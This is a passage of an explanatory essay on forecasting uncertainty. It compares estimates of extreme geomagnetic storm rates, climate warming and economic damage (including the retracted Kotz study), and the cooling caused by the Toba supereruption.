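In *On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events* (2012), the space scientist Peter Riley assumed that storm strength follows a power law and estimated a 12% chance per decade of another storm like the one in 1859. News outlets repeated the figure widely. David Roodman, who examined the risk for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy in 2015, objected that Riley had not tested the power law and had given no margin of error. Roodman applied a similar method to data from 1957 to 2014 and got 17.6% per decade. But above about 300 nanotesla, storms became rarer faster than a power law predicts. A curve from extreme-value theory fitted them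 better and gave 0.33% per decade.

Roodman thought that 0.33% looked low, because it implied only about a 6.6% chance of such a storm in the 200 years since the industrial revolution, and one had happened. In *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic "Big One"*, Roodman (2017) also found that his margin of error was too narrow. Standard methods assume a large sample, but the record contains only a few very strong storms. He tested the methods on millions of artificial data sets for which he knew the right answer, and most methods' 95% intervals contained it only 85–90% of the time. The best-performing method widened his interval from 0.0–4.0% to 0.0–11.6%, almost up to Riley's figure, and a separate correction raised his central estimate to 0.70%.

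Riley also revisited the question in *Extreme geomagnetic storms* (Riley and Love, 2017), which fitted both a power law and a lognormal distribution and gave an interval for each.

| Estimate | Assumed tail | Chance per decade | 95% interval | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riley, 2012 | power law | 12% | none | 78 years |
| Open Philanthropy, 2015 | extreme-value curve | 0.33% | 0.0–4.0% | 3,000 years |
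| Roodman, 2017 | extreme-value curve, corrected | 0.70% | 0.0–11.6% | 1,400 years |
| Riley and Love, 2017 | power law | 10.3% | 0.9–18.7% | 92 years |
| Riley and Love, 2017 | lognormal | 3.0% | 0.6–9.0% | 330 years |

The central estimates differ 36-fold, although they all come from much the same list of storms. Their intervals overlap, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks from the central estimates alone. Roodman's upper limit is close to Riley's original estimate, and the lower limit of the power-law interval is close to Roodman's central estimate.

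All five estimates also assume a constant rate, but strong storms come in clusters. If the model allows for clustering, so that a storm becomes less likely the longer ago the last one happened, the chance for 2018–2027 is 0.92%, with an interval of 0.46% to 1.87%. That interval is much narrower than the others, but the calculation assumes that no storm has reached 850 since 1859, although two probably have.

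### Older storms and a near miss

Researchers can estimate the strength of storms that happened before 1957 from magnetic readings and reports of auroras, the lights that storms produce in the sky. Cliver and colleagues cite an estimate of 907 nanotesla, give or take 132, for a storm in May 1921, and suggest about 1,000 for one in February 1872. The newest estimate they give for the 1859 storm is 949 nanotesla.

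Studies that start their record at a great storm because it happened will overestimate the rate, so it is fairer to leave out the 1859 storm and count only later ones. Two storms in 167 years means one every 84 years, or an 11% chance per decade. With only two events, the 95% range is wide, covering average intervals of roughly 23 to 690 years. Even so, the count is hard to reconcile with the lowest estimates. If Roodman's 0.70% per decade were right, the chance of two or more such storms since 1859 would be under 1%. With Riley and Love's lognormal estimate, it would be about 9%.

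The count depends on uncertain measurements. The storm of 1921 may have been weaker than 850, and the figure for 1872 is based mainly on auroras and on a single observatory in India, whose record has a gap at the peak. But the older storms are still evidence against a low upper limit. *A limit for the values of the Dst geomagnetic index* (2024) fitted an extreme-value curve to the storms of 1957–2014 and found an upper limit of about 851, which would make 1859 the worst possible case. If the estimates for 1859, 1872 and 1921 are right, all three storms exceeded that limit.

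On 23 July 2012 the Sun threw out a huge cloud of material that missed the Earth but passed a spacecraft called STEREO, which measured it. Cliver and colleagues report a calculation that it could have caused a storm of 1,182 nanotesla if it had hit the Earth under the worst conditions. Another calculation gives about 1,400 nanotesla for the storm of August 1972 if the magnetic field in the material had pointed south. Neither event appears as an extreme storm in the Dst record, so a forecaster who uses only that record misses evidence about how often the Sun produces such eruptions.

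Estimates diverge even further for storms stronger than 850 nanotesla. Early work put the 1859 storm at 1,760 nanotesla. Yermolaev, Lodkina and colleagues (2012) estimated in *Occurrence rate of extreme magnetic storms* that a storm of that strength happens about once in 500 years, or a 2% chance per decade. The clustering model gives a chance of 0.0005% per decade, about 4,000 times lower.

### Particle storms and flares on other stars

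The Sun sometimes sends out bursts of fast particles, which produce radioactive carbon when they hit the atmosphere. Trees absorb the carbon, and scientists can date it to the year by counting rings. In 2012 researchers found that radioactive carbon in a Japanese cedar rose sharply around AD 775, and others later traced the rise to the Sun. Vasilyev, Krivova and Usoskin (2026), in *Linking Solar Magnetism, Extreme Solar Particle Events and Stellar Superflares*, count seven such events and two candidates over about 15,000 years, roughly one every 1,500 years. One event can bring more particles than a thousand years of normal solar activity.

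Forecasters cannot estimate how often extreme magnetic storms happen by counting the particle storms recorded in tree rings. *36Cl Concentrations from Polar Ice Cores Set New Constraints* (2026) examined the 31 largest magnetic storms since 1957 and found that only ten came within five days of a severe particle storm. The 1859 magnetic storm may not have come with a particle storm large enough to leave a trace in ice. Tree rings show that the Sun can produce particle storms far more extreme than any that instruments have measured, which is a reason to distrust an upper limit based on sixty years of data.

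Astronomers have tried to lengthen the record by watching Sun-like stars. In *Sun-like stars produce superflares roughly once per century*, Vasilyev, Reinhold and colleagues (2024) used the Kepler space telescope's observations of 56,450 such stars over four years, which add up to about 220,000 years of stellar activity. They found 2,889 superflares, which are flares far more powerful than any seen on the Sun. They concluded that superflares above 10³⁴ erg, at least 15 times the energy of the 1859 flare, happen about once a century per star.

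Whether this rate applies to the Sun is a reference class problem. Earlier studies left out stars with unknown rotation periods, and one put the rate at once in 6,000 years. The 2024 team included these stars because the Sun's own rotation would be hard to detect from a distance. They accept that the flaring stars may differ from the Sun in some way their selection missed. About 30% of flaring stars are known to have a companion star that could be the source or trigger of the flares.

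If the Sun produced a superflare every century, there would have been about 150 in the period covered by the tree rings, yet researchers have found only nine particle storms or candidates. Either superflares rarely come with extreme particle storms, or the Sun has fewer superflares than those stars. *Placing the Solar System in its Astrophysical Context* (2025) favours the second explanation, because even the event of AD 775 seems to fall short of a superflare. Extrapolating from the Sun's own X-ray flares gives a return period of more than a million years, but according to the 2026 review, this figure and the stellar rates rest on different measurements and are not directly comparable.

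A flare also differs from a magnetic storm. It is a burst of light and other radiation, and it may not throw out any material that could reach the Earth. *Using Extreme Value Theory for Determining the Probability of Carrington-Like Solar Flares* (Elvidge and Angling, 2016) estimates that flares the size of the 1859 one have a return period of about 100 years, or 30 years in the worst case.

### Allowing for a wrong model

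Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg have argued that a very low probability is only as trustworthy as the reasoning behind it. If A means that the reasoning is sound, the probability of an event X is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident in the curve that gives 0.33% per decade, and thinks that if it is wrong, Riley's 12% is right. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.33% + 0.1 × 12%, or about 1.5%. Four-fifths of that comes from the possibility that the preferred curve is wrong, so evidence about which curve is right could change the result far more than a more precise fit would.

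Forecasts of occurrence are therefore very uncertain too. For supereruptions, the low and high ends of the Rougier estimate differ by a factor of about 9, which grows to about 140 if we include the whole older range. For a storm like that of 1859, the lowest and highest central estimates differ by a factor of about 36. That means a chance of 3% to 72% over the next century, though the storms of 1872 and 1921 make the lower end of that range hard to believe.

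## Climate change: predicting the warming and predicting the damage

Climate change is already under way, so forecasters need to predict how much more greenhouse gas people will emit, how much the planet will warm, how the warming will change the weather in each region, and how much those changes will cost. Scientists have published forecasts of global warming since about 1970, so they can now compare the early ones with the warming that followed. They have had less time to check regional forecasts, and they can hardly check economic ones at all.

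### Emissions and warming

Climate scientists usually forecast the warming that would follow from each of several emissions scenarios, rather than forecasting emissions themselves, which depend on governments, prices and technology. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that the planet would be 1.4 °C warmer in 2081–2100 than in 1850–1900 if people cut emissions deeply and at once, and 4.4 °C warmer, about three times as much, if they used fossil fuels heavily. In a middle scenario the best estimate was 2.7 °C, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 3.5 °C, the top of which is only about 1.7 times the bottom.

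This makes human choices look like the larger source of uncertainty, but the comparison depends on which scenarios are credible. Emissions have not fallen as the lowest scenario assumed they would. In *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, a commentary on climate research, Pielke considers the highest scenario implausible. Without those two, the best estimates run from 1.8 to 3.6 °C, a factor of 2, not much more than the spread within the middle scenario.

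The main measure of how strongly the planet responds is climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. If the concentration rises from C₀ to C, the eventual warming from carbon dioxide is about:

ΔT = S × log₂(C/C₀)

Here S is the climate sensitivity, the warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide concentration. Because warming depends on the logarithm of the concentration, an error in predicting how much gas is added causes a proportionally smaller error in the predicted warming. Before industrialisation the concentration was about 280 parts per million. If S is 3 °C, a rise to 560 leads to 3 °C of warming and a rise to 700 leads to about 4 °C. The rise to 700 adds 50% more gas than the rise to 560 but causes only about 32% more warming.

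In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, was between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, with 3 °C the most probable value. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013. In 2021 it gave a best estimate of 3 °C and narrowed the range to between 2.5 and 4 °C, after combining temperature measurements with evidence about ancient climates and studies of how clouds respond to warming. It gave at least a two-thirds chance that the true value lies in the narrower range, and its 90% range was 2 to 5 °C. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the worst outcomes should weigh heavily in climate policy because climate sensitivity could be much higher than the best estimate.

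Early forecasts of warming have done well. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections from models published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten matched the observed warming within the margin of error.

A projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases, or because people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. To separate these causes, Hausfather and his co-authors also divided the warming by the change in forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to each square metre of the Earth. In a hypothetical case, a model projects 1.0 °C of warming from 2.0 extra watts per square metre, and the planet then warms by 0.8 °C from 1.6 watts. The projection is 25% too high, but the warming per watt is 0.5 °C in both cases,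 so the model responded correctly. After this adjustment, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations, according to Hausfather's (2020) summary of the study.

The best-known early miss was the 1988 middle scenario of the NASA climate scientist James Hansen, which projected about 50% more warming than happened. It assumed too much methane and too many chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that governments agreed to phase out after 1987 to protect the ozone layer. Hansen's model was roughly right about the physics, but human decisions were harder to predict, and he could not have known how well the ozone treaty would work.

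RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, took these results as a sign that current models are right for mostly the right reasons, while accepting that climate sensitivity is still uncertain. A few decades of warming are a limited test of sensitivity, because a model with too high a sensitivity can still match the record if it also overestimates the cooling effect of air pollution. Kornhuber (2024) notes in *Global emergence of regional heatwave hotspots outpaces climate model simulations* that some of the newest models project too much warming. The IPCC therefore adjusted the models' results for its 2021 forecasts to fit observed warming and other evidence about sensitivity.

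### Regional climate

The planet's average temperature depends mainly on how much energy it absorbs and loses. Winds and ocean currents move heat around without changing the total much, but they strongly affect the climate of any one region. A model can therefore predict the global average accurately and still be wrong about the climate of France.

Models correctly predicted some regional patterns, including that land would warm more than ocean and that the Arctic would warm the most (Shaw and Kang, 2026). Shaw and Kang attribute these successes to physical laws and to the assumption that large-scale and small-scale processes are well separated. They also find that differences between models and observations are accumulating as the planet warms further, especially at regional scales.

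Slides by the climate scientist Tiffany Shaw (2026), for example, cite research showing that heat waves in Western Europe warmed 3.5 to 4 times as fast as the global average from 1979 to 2020, an increase that models did not capture. Shaw also lists the Walker circulation, a loop of air that rises over the western tropical Pacific and sinks over the eastern side. Most models predicted that it would weaken as the planet warmed, but it has strengthened since about 1980. The circulation affects rainfall in the Americas, Africa and Asia.

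Even a good model can differ from the observed trend by chance, because weather patterns vary naturally over decades and there is only one Earth to observe. Scientists therefore run a model many times to see how much its trends vary by chance. If 100 runs give warming trends between 0.1 and 0.5 °C per decade and the observed trend is 0.6 °C, chance is an unlikely explanation unless the model produces too little natural variation. The mismatch could also come from errors in the observations or in the pollution data that modellers feed into the model. Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025) write in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* that this kind of comparison is becoming possible because the effects of human emissions are now emerging from natural variation.

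Shaw and Bjorn Stevens, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, set out the mismatches in *The other climate crisis* (2025). According to the institute's *Regional climate signals pose new challenges for climate science*, they do not think the mismatches weaken the case for cutting emissions, because scientists predicted global warming correctly. The mismatches matter for adaptation because a city deciding how many cooling centres to build needs to know about its own heat waves, and the global average is little help.

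### Whether the Atlantic circulation will collapse

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north to the seas around Greenland and Iceland, where the water cools, sinks and flows back south deep below the surface. Warming and fresh water from melting ice make the surface water lighter, so less of it sinks. The circulation might shut down past some threshold and stay off even if the climate cooled again.

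Scientists disagree about whether and when the Atlantic overturning circulation could collapse. The IPCC concluded in 2021 that the circulation would very likely weaken this century and, with medium confidence, that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100. In 2023 the Danish researchers Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated that it would collapse around the middle of the century if emissions continued, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095. Direct measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so they used sea-surface temperatures since 1870 as a substitute. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold. The Ditlevsens measured this slowing and extrapolated to the date when recovery would stop.

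The climate scientist Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the same kind of method in 2024, varying the temperature data and the assumptions. Their estimated dates ran from 2050 to 8065. In 2025, Jonathan Baker and colleagues simulated extreme greenhouse warming and large inflows of fresh water in 34 climate models. The circulation weakened in all of them but did not stop completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. This is evidence against a complete shutdown, though models that are wrong about regional trends may also be wrong about an ocean current.

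Scientists agree more about the direction of the physical effects. A collapse would cool north-western Europe and shift the tropical rain belts southwards, although the amount of cooling would depend on how much the planet had already warmed. Whether and when a collapse will happen is at least as hard to forecast as its immediate physical effects.

### What a degree of warming costs

A damage function is a formula that turns a rise in temperature into a loss of economic output. The best-known one comes from DICE, a model of the climate and the economy by William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2018. The 2017 version was:

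D = 0.00236 × T²

T is the warming since before industrialisation, in degrees Celsius, and D is the share of world output lost. At 3 °C the loss is 0.00236 × 3², or 2.1%. At 6 °C it is 8.5%. A 2.1% loss is less than one year of growth for the world economy.

Because the formula squares the temperature, the range of predicted losses is wider than the range of temperatures. The IPCC's range of 2.1 to 3.5 °C for the middle scenario, a factor of 1.7, becomes a loss of 1.0% to 2.9%, a factor of 2.8. This would still be a fairly precise forecast if economists were sure of the formula, but they disagree about it far more than climate scientists disagree about the temperature.

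Hill and Mahat, in *Climate Change Is Affecting the Economy. But Proving So Is a Challenge*, attribute part of the problem to omissions in early models. In 1991 Nordhaus assumed that climate change would not directly affect 87% of US industry, because the work took place in controlled environments. But floods stop factories, and power stations shut down when their cooling water gets too warm.

Later versions of DICE include more kinds of damage. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) breaks down the 2023 version's loss at 3 °C. Published studies of the effects of warming account for 1.62%, and an adjustment for tipping points such as melting ice sheets adds 1%. The modellers added another 0.5%, by judgement, for anything they had omitted. The total is 3.1%, about 50% higher than the 2017 figure, and nearly half of it comes from the two additions.

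| Estimate | What it includes | Loss of output at 3 °C |
|---|---|---|
| DICE, 2017 | combined results of earlier studies | 2.1% |
| DICE, 2023 | the same approach, plus tipping points and omissions | 3.1% |
| Howard and Sterner, 2025 | no catastrophes | 3.2–9.2% |
| Howard and Sterner, 2025 | catastrophes | 12.5–18.5% |
| Bilal and Känzig, 2026 | effects of global temperature on growth | 45% |

The highest figure is about 21 times the lowest. The estimates measure somewhat different things, so economists disagree less about any single quantity than this gap suggests. The gap is still far wider than the disagreement about how much the planet will warm.

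Howard and Sterner (2025), in *Methodology Matters*, statistically combined many earlier estimates, an approach also used for DICE. Their best estimate is 7.1% to 12.6%, depending on how narrowly they define a catastrophe. This is 2 to 4 times the DICE estimate, although both draw on much the same literature. They attribute their higher result mainly to how they searched for, selected and weighted studies. They included more independent studies and corrected for differences in method.

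The range from 3.2% to 9.2% depends on whether warming affects the economy's growth rate or only its level. Suppose an economy grows at 2% a year and warming lowers output by 0.5%. If the loss affects only the level, the economy is still 0.5% smaller after 75 years. If warming instead cuts annual growth to 1.5% throughout that period, the economy ends up 31% smaller, because (1.015/1.02)^75 is about 0.69. Output is 0.5% lower in the first year either way, so economists need long records to tell the two effects apart.

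Many economists estimate the effect from past differences between countries and years, with an equation of this form:

growth = f(temperature) + country effect + year effect + error

The country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as better schools. The year effect removes anything that affected all countries in the same year, such as a worldwide recession. The regression therefore compares countries that were unusually hot in a given year with countries that were not.

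Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig argue that this comparison misses much of the damage. If a hot year worldwide brings more storms and droughts and disrupts trade everywhere, the year effect absorbs the loss. They instead measured how output changed after changes in global temperature. According to Owen and Schneider's *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*, Bilal and Känzig estimated that 1 °C of warming would cut world output by about 19% by 2100, and 3 °C would cut it by 45%. Owen and Schneider work at the EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school. The institute uses local temperatures in its own forecasts. They consider the global approach a useful test of whether local studies miss shocks that spread through trade. But they object that a single global relationship leaves out which regions and industries suffer, information that governments and investors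 need.

The global approach also has far fewer data, because it has one temperature a year instead of one for each of nearly 200 countries. Sixty years of records therefore contain only sixty observations. Anything else that happened worldwide in a hot year can look like an effect of the heat.

Other economists think the country studies already exaggerate the damage. *Climate determinism reborn* (2025) objects to using the level of temperature to explain the rate of economic growth. Temperature trends upward and growth does not, so a lasting effect of temperature on growth implies ever larger losses. When economists rebuilt such studies within a standard model of economic growth, they found much smaller effects. Including the effects of earlier years also turned a permanent loss into a temporary one.

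Uncertainty about past weather also affects predictions of damage. Schwarzwald, Lenssen and colleagues (2026), in *Observational uncertainty is the primary source of climate uncertainty in impacts projections*, estimated the link between weather and harm using four different reconstructions of historical temperatures. The choice of reconstruction added more uncertainty to projected deaths, growth and payrolls than the differences between climate models. Small differences in past temperatures changed the estimated response, which the projections then applied to all future years.

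These disagreements affect policy through the social cost of carbon, the estimated harm from emitting one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Pielke gives the US government's interim value in 2021 as $51, and the Environmental Protection Agency's proposal in 2022 as $190. Bilal and Känzig's estimate is above $1,200.

### The retraction of Kotz, Levermann and Wenz

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published *The economic commitment of climate change* in Nature. They projected that average income worldwide would be 19% lower by 2049 than without further climate change, a loss of $38 trillion that year, almost regardless of emissions until then. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of more than 130 central banks and supervisors, incorporated the study into the scenarios that banks use to test their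 exposure to climate change.

The team had divided countries into regions, about 20 per country on average, which gave them roughly ten times as many observations as earlier studies. They also allowed a year's weather to affect growth for up to ten years afterwards.

In August 2025 Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang published a critique in Nature that focused on one country, Uzbekistan, which produces about 0.1% of the world's economic output. When they left it out, the projected loss fell from 19% to 6% in 2050 and from 62% to 23% in 2100, the Daily Herald reported. Hsiang had himself co-written a 2015 study, with Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel, that projected a 23% loss by 2100 from unchecked warming.

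The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the error to the Uzbek data for 1995–1999, which had been converted with market exchange rates instead of rates that allow for differences in prices. From 2000 the data came from Uzbekistan's own statistical agency, so recorded output jumped between 1999 and 2000 although actual output did not. The regression assumed that weather affects growth in broadly similar ways everywhere, so a false growth rate in one country could change the projected loss for the whole world. Losing Uzbekistan's thermometers, by contrast, would hardly affect the global temperature record, because stations in neighbouring countries measure much the same trend.

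Christof Schötz, a statistician at the Technical University of Munich and the Potsdam institute, found a problem with the margin of error. The team's method treated regions of the same country as independent, but Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, calculated that the parts of these regions' growth that the model could not explain had an average correlation of 0.65. A recession in the United States hits Ohio and Texas together, so including both adds less information than two independent regions would.

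For a simple average of n observations that all have correlation ρ with one another, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 20 regions and a correlation of 0.65 between them, the effective number of independent regions is 20/13.35, or about 1.5. Dividing a country into 20 regions then gives little more information than treating it as one.

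When Schötz allowed for the correlation, annual mean temperature, the most important variable in the study, no longer had a statistically significant effect. The original study had found that the damage from high and low emissions would become distinguishable in 2049, but in Schötz's version this did not happen before 2100. Several tests favoured a model with no climate variables at all. These data therefore cannot show the effect reliably, but this does not mean that climate change does no harm.

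The Potsdam team corrected the Uzbek data, removed growth rates that spanned a change of data source, and added a control for trends unrelated to climate. The projected loss fell from 19% to 17%. They also allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart, which widened the likely range from 11–29% to 6–31%. The projected yearly loss fell from $38 trillion to $32 trillion, as the institute reported in *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025).

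The revised estimate of 17% is much closer to the original than to the 6% that critics found by leaving Uzbekistan out. The revised analysis uses additional controls that make the model less sensitive to that country. According to the revised analysis, leaving Uzbekistan out now gives a result within its new range, but that range begins at 6%, so the result could still be much lower than the central estimate.

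Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025), a site that follows withdrawn research, that the revision had not solved the problem he raised. He thinks that regions move together because they share an economy, however far apart they are. In his figures, regions more than 1,000 kilometres apart had a correlation of 0.66 if they were in the same country and about zero otherwise. In a statement to the site, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (2025) passed on the authors' reply that correlations decay with distance. They had also published results with a 1,000-kilometre limit and with no limit inside a country.

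Nature decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 and planned to submit a new version. They maintain that climate change does substantial economic damage, that this damage exceeds the cost of ambitious emission cuts, and that the poorest countries, which have contributed least to the problem, suffer most.

The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* defends the field by pointing out that the institute's own projections, which use different data, have the same sign and order of magnitude as the retracted ones. This is good evidence that the error in the Uzbek data did not create the whole result, but weaker evidence that the number is right, since both sets of projections rest on the same kind of regression.

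### Whether history can reveal the damage

Finbar Curtin and Matthew Burgess, economists at the University of Wyoming, argue in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship* (2026) that even good historical records cannot show how much climate change will cost. The effect of temperature on an economy differs between countries, and it changes as people grow richer and can afford air conditioning or irrigation. Measuring it would require many observations of each country at each stage of its development, but each country has only one history. Studies must therefore assume some of the variation away, for example by fitting a single curve to every country since 1960.

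In a summary of the paper, Curtin compares El Salvador with Iraq. They have the same average temperature, but El Salvador has a tropical climate and a service economy, while Iraq is a desert country that depends on oil. Output has responded differently to temperature in the two countries, but a single curve gives them the same response.

Curtin and Burgess also repeated three prominent studies, including one by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel. Removing 6 of that study's more than 6,000 observations reduced the estimated effect by about a quarter. The influential observations were economic disasters and booms that happened to fall in unusually hot or cold years. Rwanda's genocide took place in a hot year, and Armenia's economy collapsed with the Soviet Union in a cold one. When economists pool data from all countries, such events affect their estimates of what warming will cost the United States.

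The objection to Bilal and Känzig's work is that it treats every change in global temperature as equivalent, so that 0.1 °C of warming from El Niño must have the same economic effect as 0.1 °C from greenhouse gases. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, causes much of the year-to-year variation in global temperature and also changes rainfall around the world. Curtin and Burgess found that the main results changed when they allowed for El Niño.

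Some readers took the paper as evidence that climate change does little economic harm. Garvin Jabusch, who runs an investment firm that favours clean energy, replied that the finding is about measurement. The paper's authors checked his description of it. He argues that harm nobody can measure precisely may be very large, and recommends investments that would pay off whatever the damage turns out to be. Pielke draws a broader conclusion than the paper does. He thinks that linking an index of climate to an index of output cannot produce a meaningful result, and that the whole literature shares the flaws behind the Kotz retraction.

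Curtin and Burgess make a strong case against trusting any single figure, but a weaker one against using history to rule figures out. If a damage function implies that a country's economy should have shrunk in years when it grew quickly, economists can count that against the function without knowing the true one.

### Testing damage functions against actual growth

Economists from the International Monetary Fund and research institutes in Italy and Switzerland tried such a test in *When Forecasts Meet Reality* (Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues, 2026). Nobody can observe how fast each country would have grown without climate change, so they used the IMF's five-year growth forecasts as a substitute, since IMF staff did not systematically allow for future weather or warming in them.

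They took the forecasts from 2010 to 2014, which covered growth up to 2019, and so avoided the financial crisis and the pandemic. For each of nine damage functions, they calculated the loss implied by the temperatures that followed and applied it to the forecast:

adjusted forecast = IMF forecast × (1 + climate effect)

The climate effect is negative for a loss. If a damage function is roughly right, the adjusted forecast should be closer to what happened.

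The team first checked whether the IMF forecasts ignored climate. Using the equation from Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, they found the expected link between temperature and actual growth. The link mostly disappeared when they replaced actual growth with forecasts made a year or more ahead. This is evidence that the link does not come from slow national trends, which IMF staff would have built into their forecasts. The result does not answer Curtin and Burgess's point about disasters, since the IMF did not predict the Rwandan genocide either. After the team allowed for differences between countries and years and for national trends, temperature and rainfall explained only 0.3% of the remaining variation in growth.

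The IMF forecasts missed by an average of 6.25% of a country's initial output per person. The damage function based on Howard and Sterner's work reduced this error the most, by 0.36 percentage points, while the 2023 DICE function reduced it by 0.06. Bilal and Känzig's function increased the error by 0.25 points. It implied large losses between 2014 and 2019 in countries such as Canada, Japan and Egypt, which did not match their actual growth.

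The ranking is less informative than it looks because IMF forecasts are usually too optimistic. Any function that subtracts a little from every country's growth will improve the forecasts, even if the optimism has nothing to do with climate. When the team subtracted only the average optimism, the error fell by 0.56 points, more than with any damage function. Emmerling and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the bias goes back to the 1970s, before most of the warming. The better test is whether a function correctly predicts which countries would do worse than others, and several functions made that part of the forecast less accurate.

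The evidence against Bilal and Känzig's function is also mixed. The function did worse than the plain forecast on average error over five years, but better on the error accumulated by the end of the fifth year. Losses that build up slowly would produce this pattern, but chance could also produce it.

The team gave more weight to the functions that did best, left out those that did badly, and estimated that warming since 2010 had lowered Europe's output in 2023 by about 1%. The planet warmed by only about 0.2 °C during the test years. A world at 3 °C would be about 1.9 °C warmer than in 2019, so the damage estimates for that world, which differ 21-fold, cover nearly ten times as much warming as anyone has been able to test them on.

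## Supereruptions: predicting the cooling and the loss of food

Scientists can predict how much greenhouse gases will warm the planet much better than they can predict the damage. For a supereruption, they also disagree about the change in temperature. Estimates of how much the eruption of Toba in Indonesia cooled the planet about 74,000 years ago range from less than 1.5 °C to 17 °C, and some researchers think such an eruption could cause warming. Much of the disagreement comes from uncertainty about the size of the droplets that volcanic sulphur forms high in the atmosphere.

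### How sulphur cools the planet

Most volcanic ash falls out of the air within days or weeks, so an eruption's lasting effect on the climate comes mainly from sulphur dioxide gas. A powerful eruption carries the gas into the stratosphere, the layer of air between about 10 and 50 kilometres up, where no rain washes it out. There it reacts with hydroxyl, a short-lived molecule of oxygen and hydrogen, to form sulphuric acid, which condenses with water into droplets called sulphate particles. The largest eruptions release more gas than the available hydroxyl can quickly convert, so the particles take longer to form.

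Sulphate particles cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and warm it by absorbing heat that would otherwise escape to space. For the same mass of sulphate, large particles reflect much less sunlight than small ones but absorb almost as much heat. *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions?* (McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues, 2024) puts the balance point at a radius of about 2 micrometres, above which particles would warm the surface. After Pinatubo's eruption in 1991, the particles' average radius peaked at about 0.55 micrometres.

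Geometry explains part of this. The total mass M of N particles of radius r is proportional to N × r³, but the area that they present to sunlight is proportional to N × r². Dividing the second by the first gives:

area ∝ M / r

Doubling the radius therefore halves the area that blocks sunlight. Larger particles also fall faster, so the layer disappears sooner.

Particles grow by colliding and merging, which happens more often when there are more of them. Researchers usually assume that the radius increases with the mass of sulphur dioxide according to a power law:

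r = r₀ × (M / M₀)^k

Here r₀ and M₀ are the values for Pinatubo, 0.55 micrometres and 18 million tonnes. If all the extra sulphur formed new particles of the same size, k would be 0. If it all condensed onto the same number of particles, each particle's volume would grow in proportion to the mass of sulphur, and k would be 1/3. For an eruption that released 2,000 million tonnes, 111 times as much as Pinatubo, the radius would be 0.55 micrometres if k is 0, 1.79 if k is 1/4, and 2.64 if k is 1/3. Particles of the smallest size would cause extreme cooling, and particles of the largest size would cause warming.

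The 1257 eruption of Samalas in Indonesia is good evidence that particle size matters. It put about ten times as much sulphate into the stratosphere as Pinatubo did, according to *Limited temperature response to the very large AD 1258 volcanic eruption* (Timmreck, Lorenz and colleagues, 2009). Yet the planet cooled little more than the 0.4 °C that followed Pinatubo. The team could explain this only by including particle growth in their climate model.

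### Why the sulphur and the particle size are uncertain

Toba erupted at least 2,800 cubic kilometres of magma, but the amount of sulphur it released cannot be worked out from that volume alone. Black, Lamarque and colleagues (2021), in *Global climate disruption and regional climate shelters after the Toba supereruption*, cite estimates from 70 to 6,600 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, a 94-fold range. Magma of Toba's type dissolves little sulphur, but a separate fluid in the magma chamber may have held much more, and geologists disagree about whether this fluid existed.

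Ice cores contain several sulphate peaks of about the right age, which suggest between 150 and 350 million tonnes. But researchers have not found Toba's ash in any of them, so they cannot be sure which peak, if any, came from Toba. Estimates of the sulphur from ice may also be too low, because the largest particles could have fallen before reaching the poles.

The size of the particles left no record. Sulphate in old ice has mixed and compacted, so it can show how much fell but not whether it fell as many small particles or fewer large ones. Scientists can't learn the particle size from recent eruptions either, because no eruption observed with modern instruments released more sulphur dioxide than Pinatubo. Even Pinatubo's particles were measured directly at only a few places and along a few flight paths.

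Researchers therefore calculate particle size with models of how particles form, merge and fall. For an eruption of 2,000 million tonnes, McGraw and colleagues found that peak radii in earlier studies ranged from 0.75 to 1.87 micrometres, a 2.5-fold difference. They think the true value may lie outside that range, because most of the studies used one of the same two models and nobody can check any of them against a real supereruption.

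### Four predictions for Toba

In 2009 the climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues simulated Toba with two climate models, assuming that the particles were no larger than Pinatubo's. In the first model they released 100 times as much sulphur as Pinatubo, and the planet cooled by 10 °C. In the second they tried amounts from 33 to 900 times Pinatubo's, and the cooling ranged from 8 to 17 °C. Temperatures recovered within a few decades, and none of the simulations started an ice age, although some researchers had blamed one on Toba.

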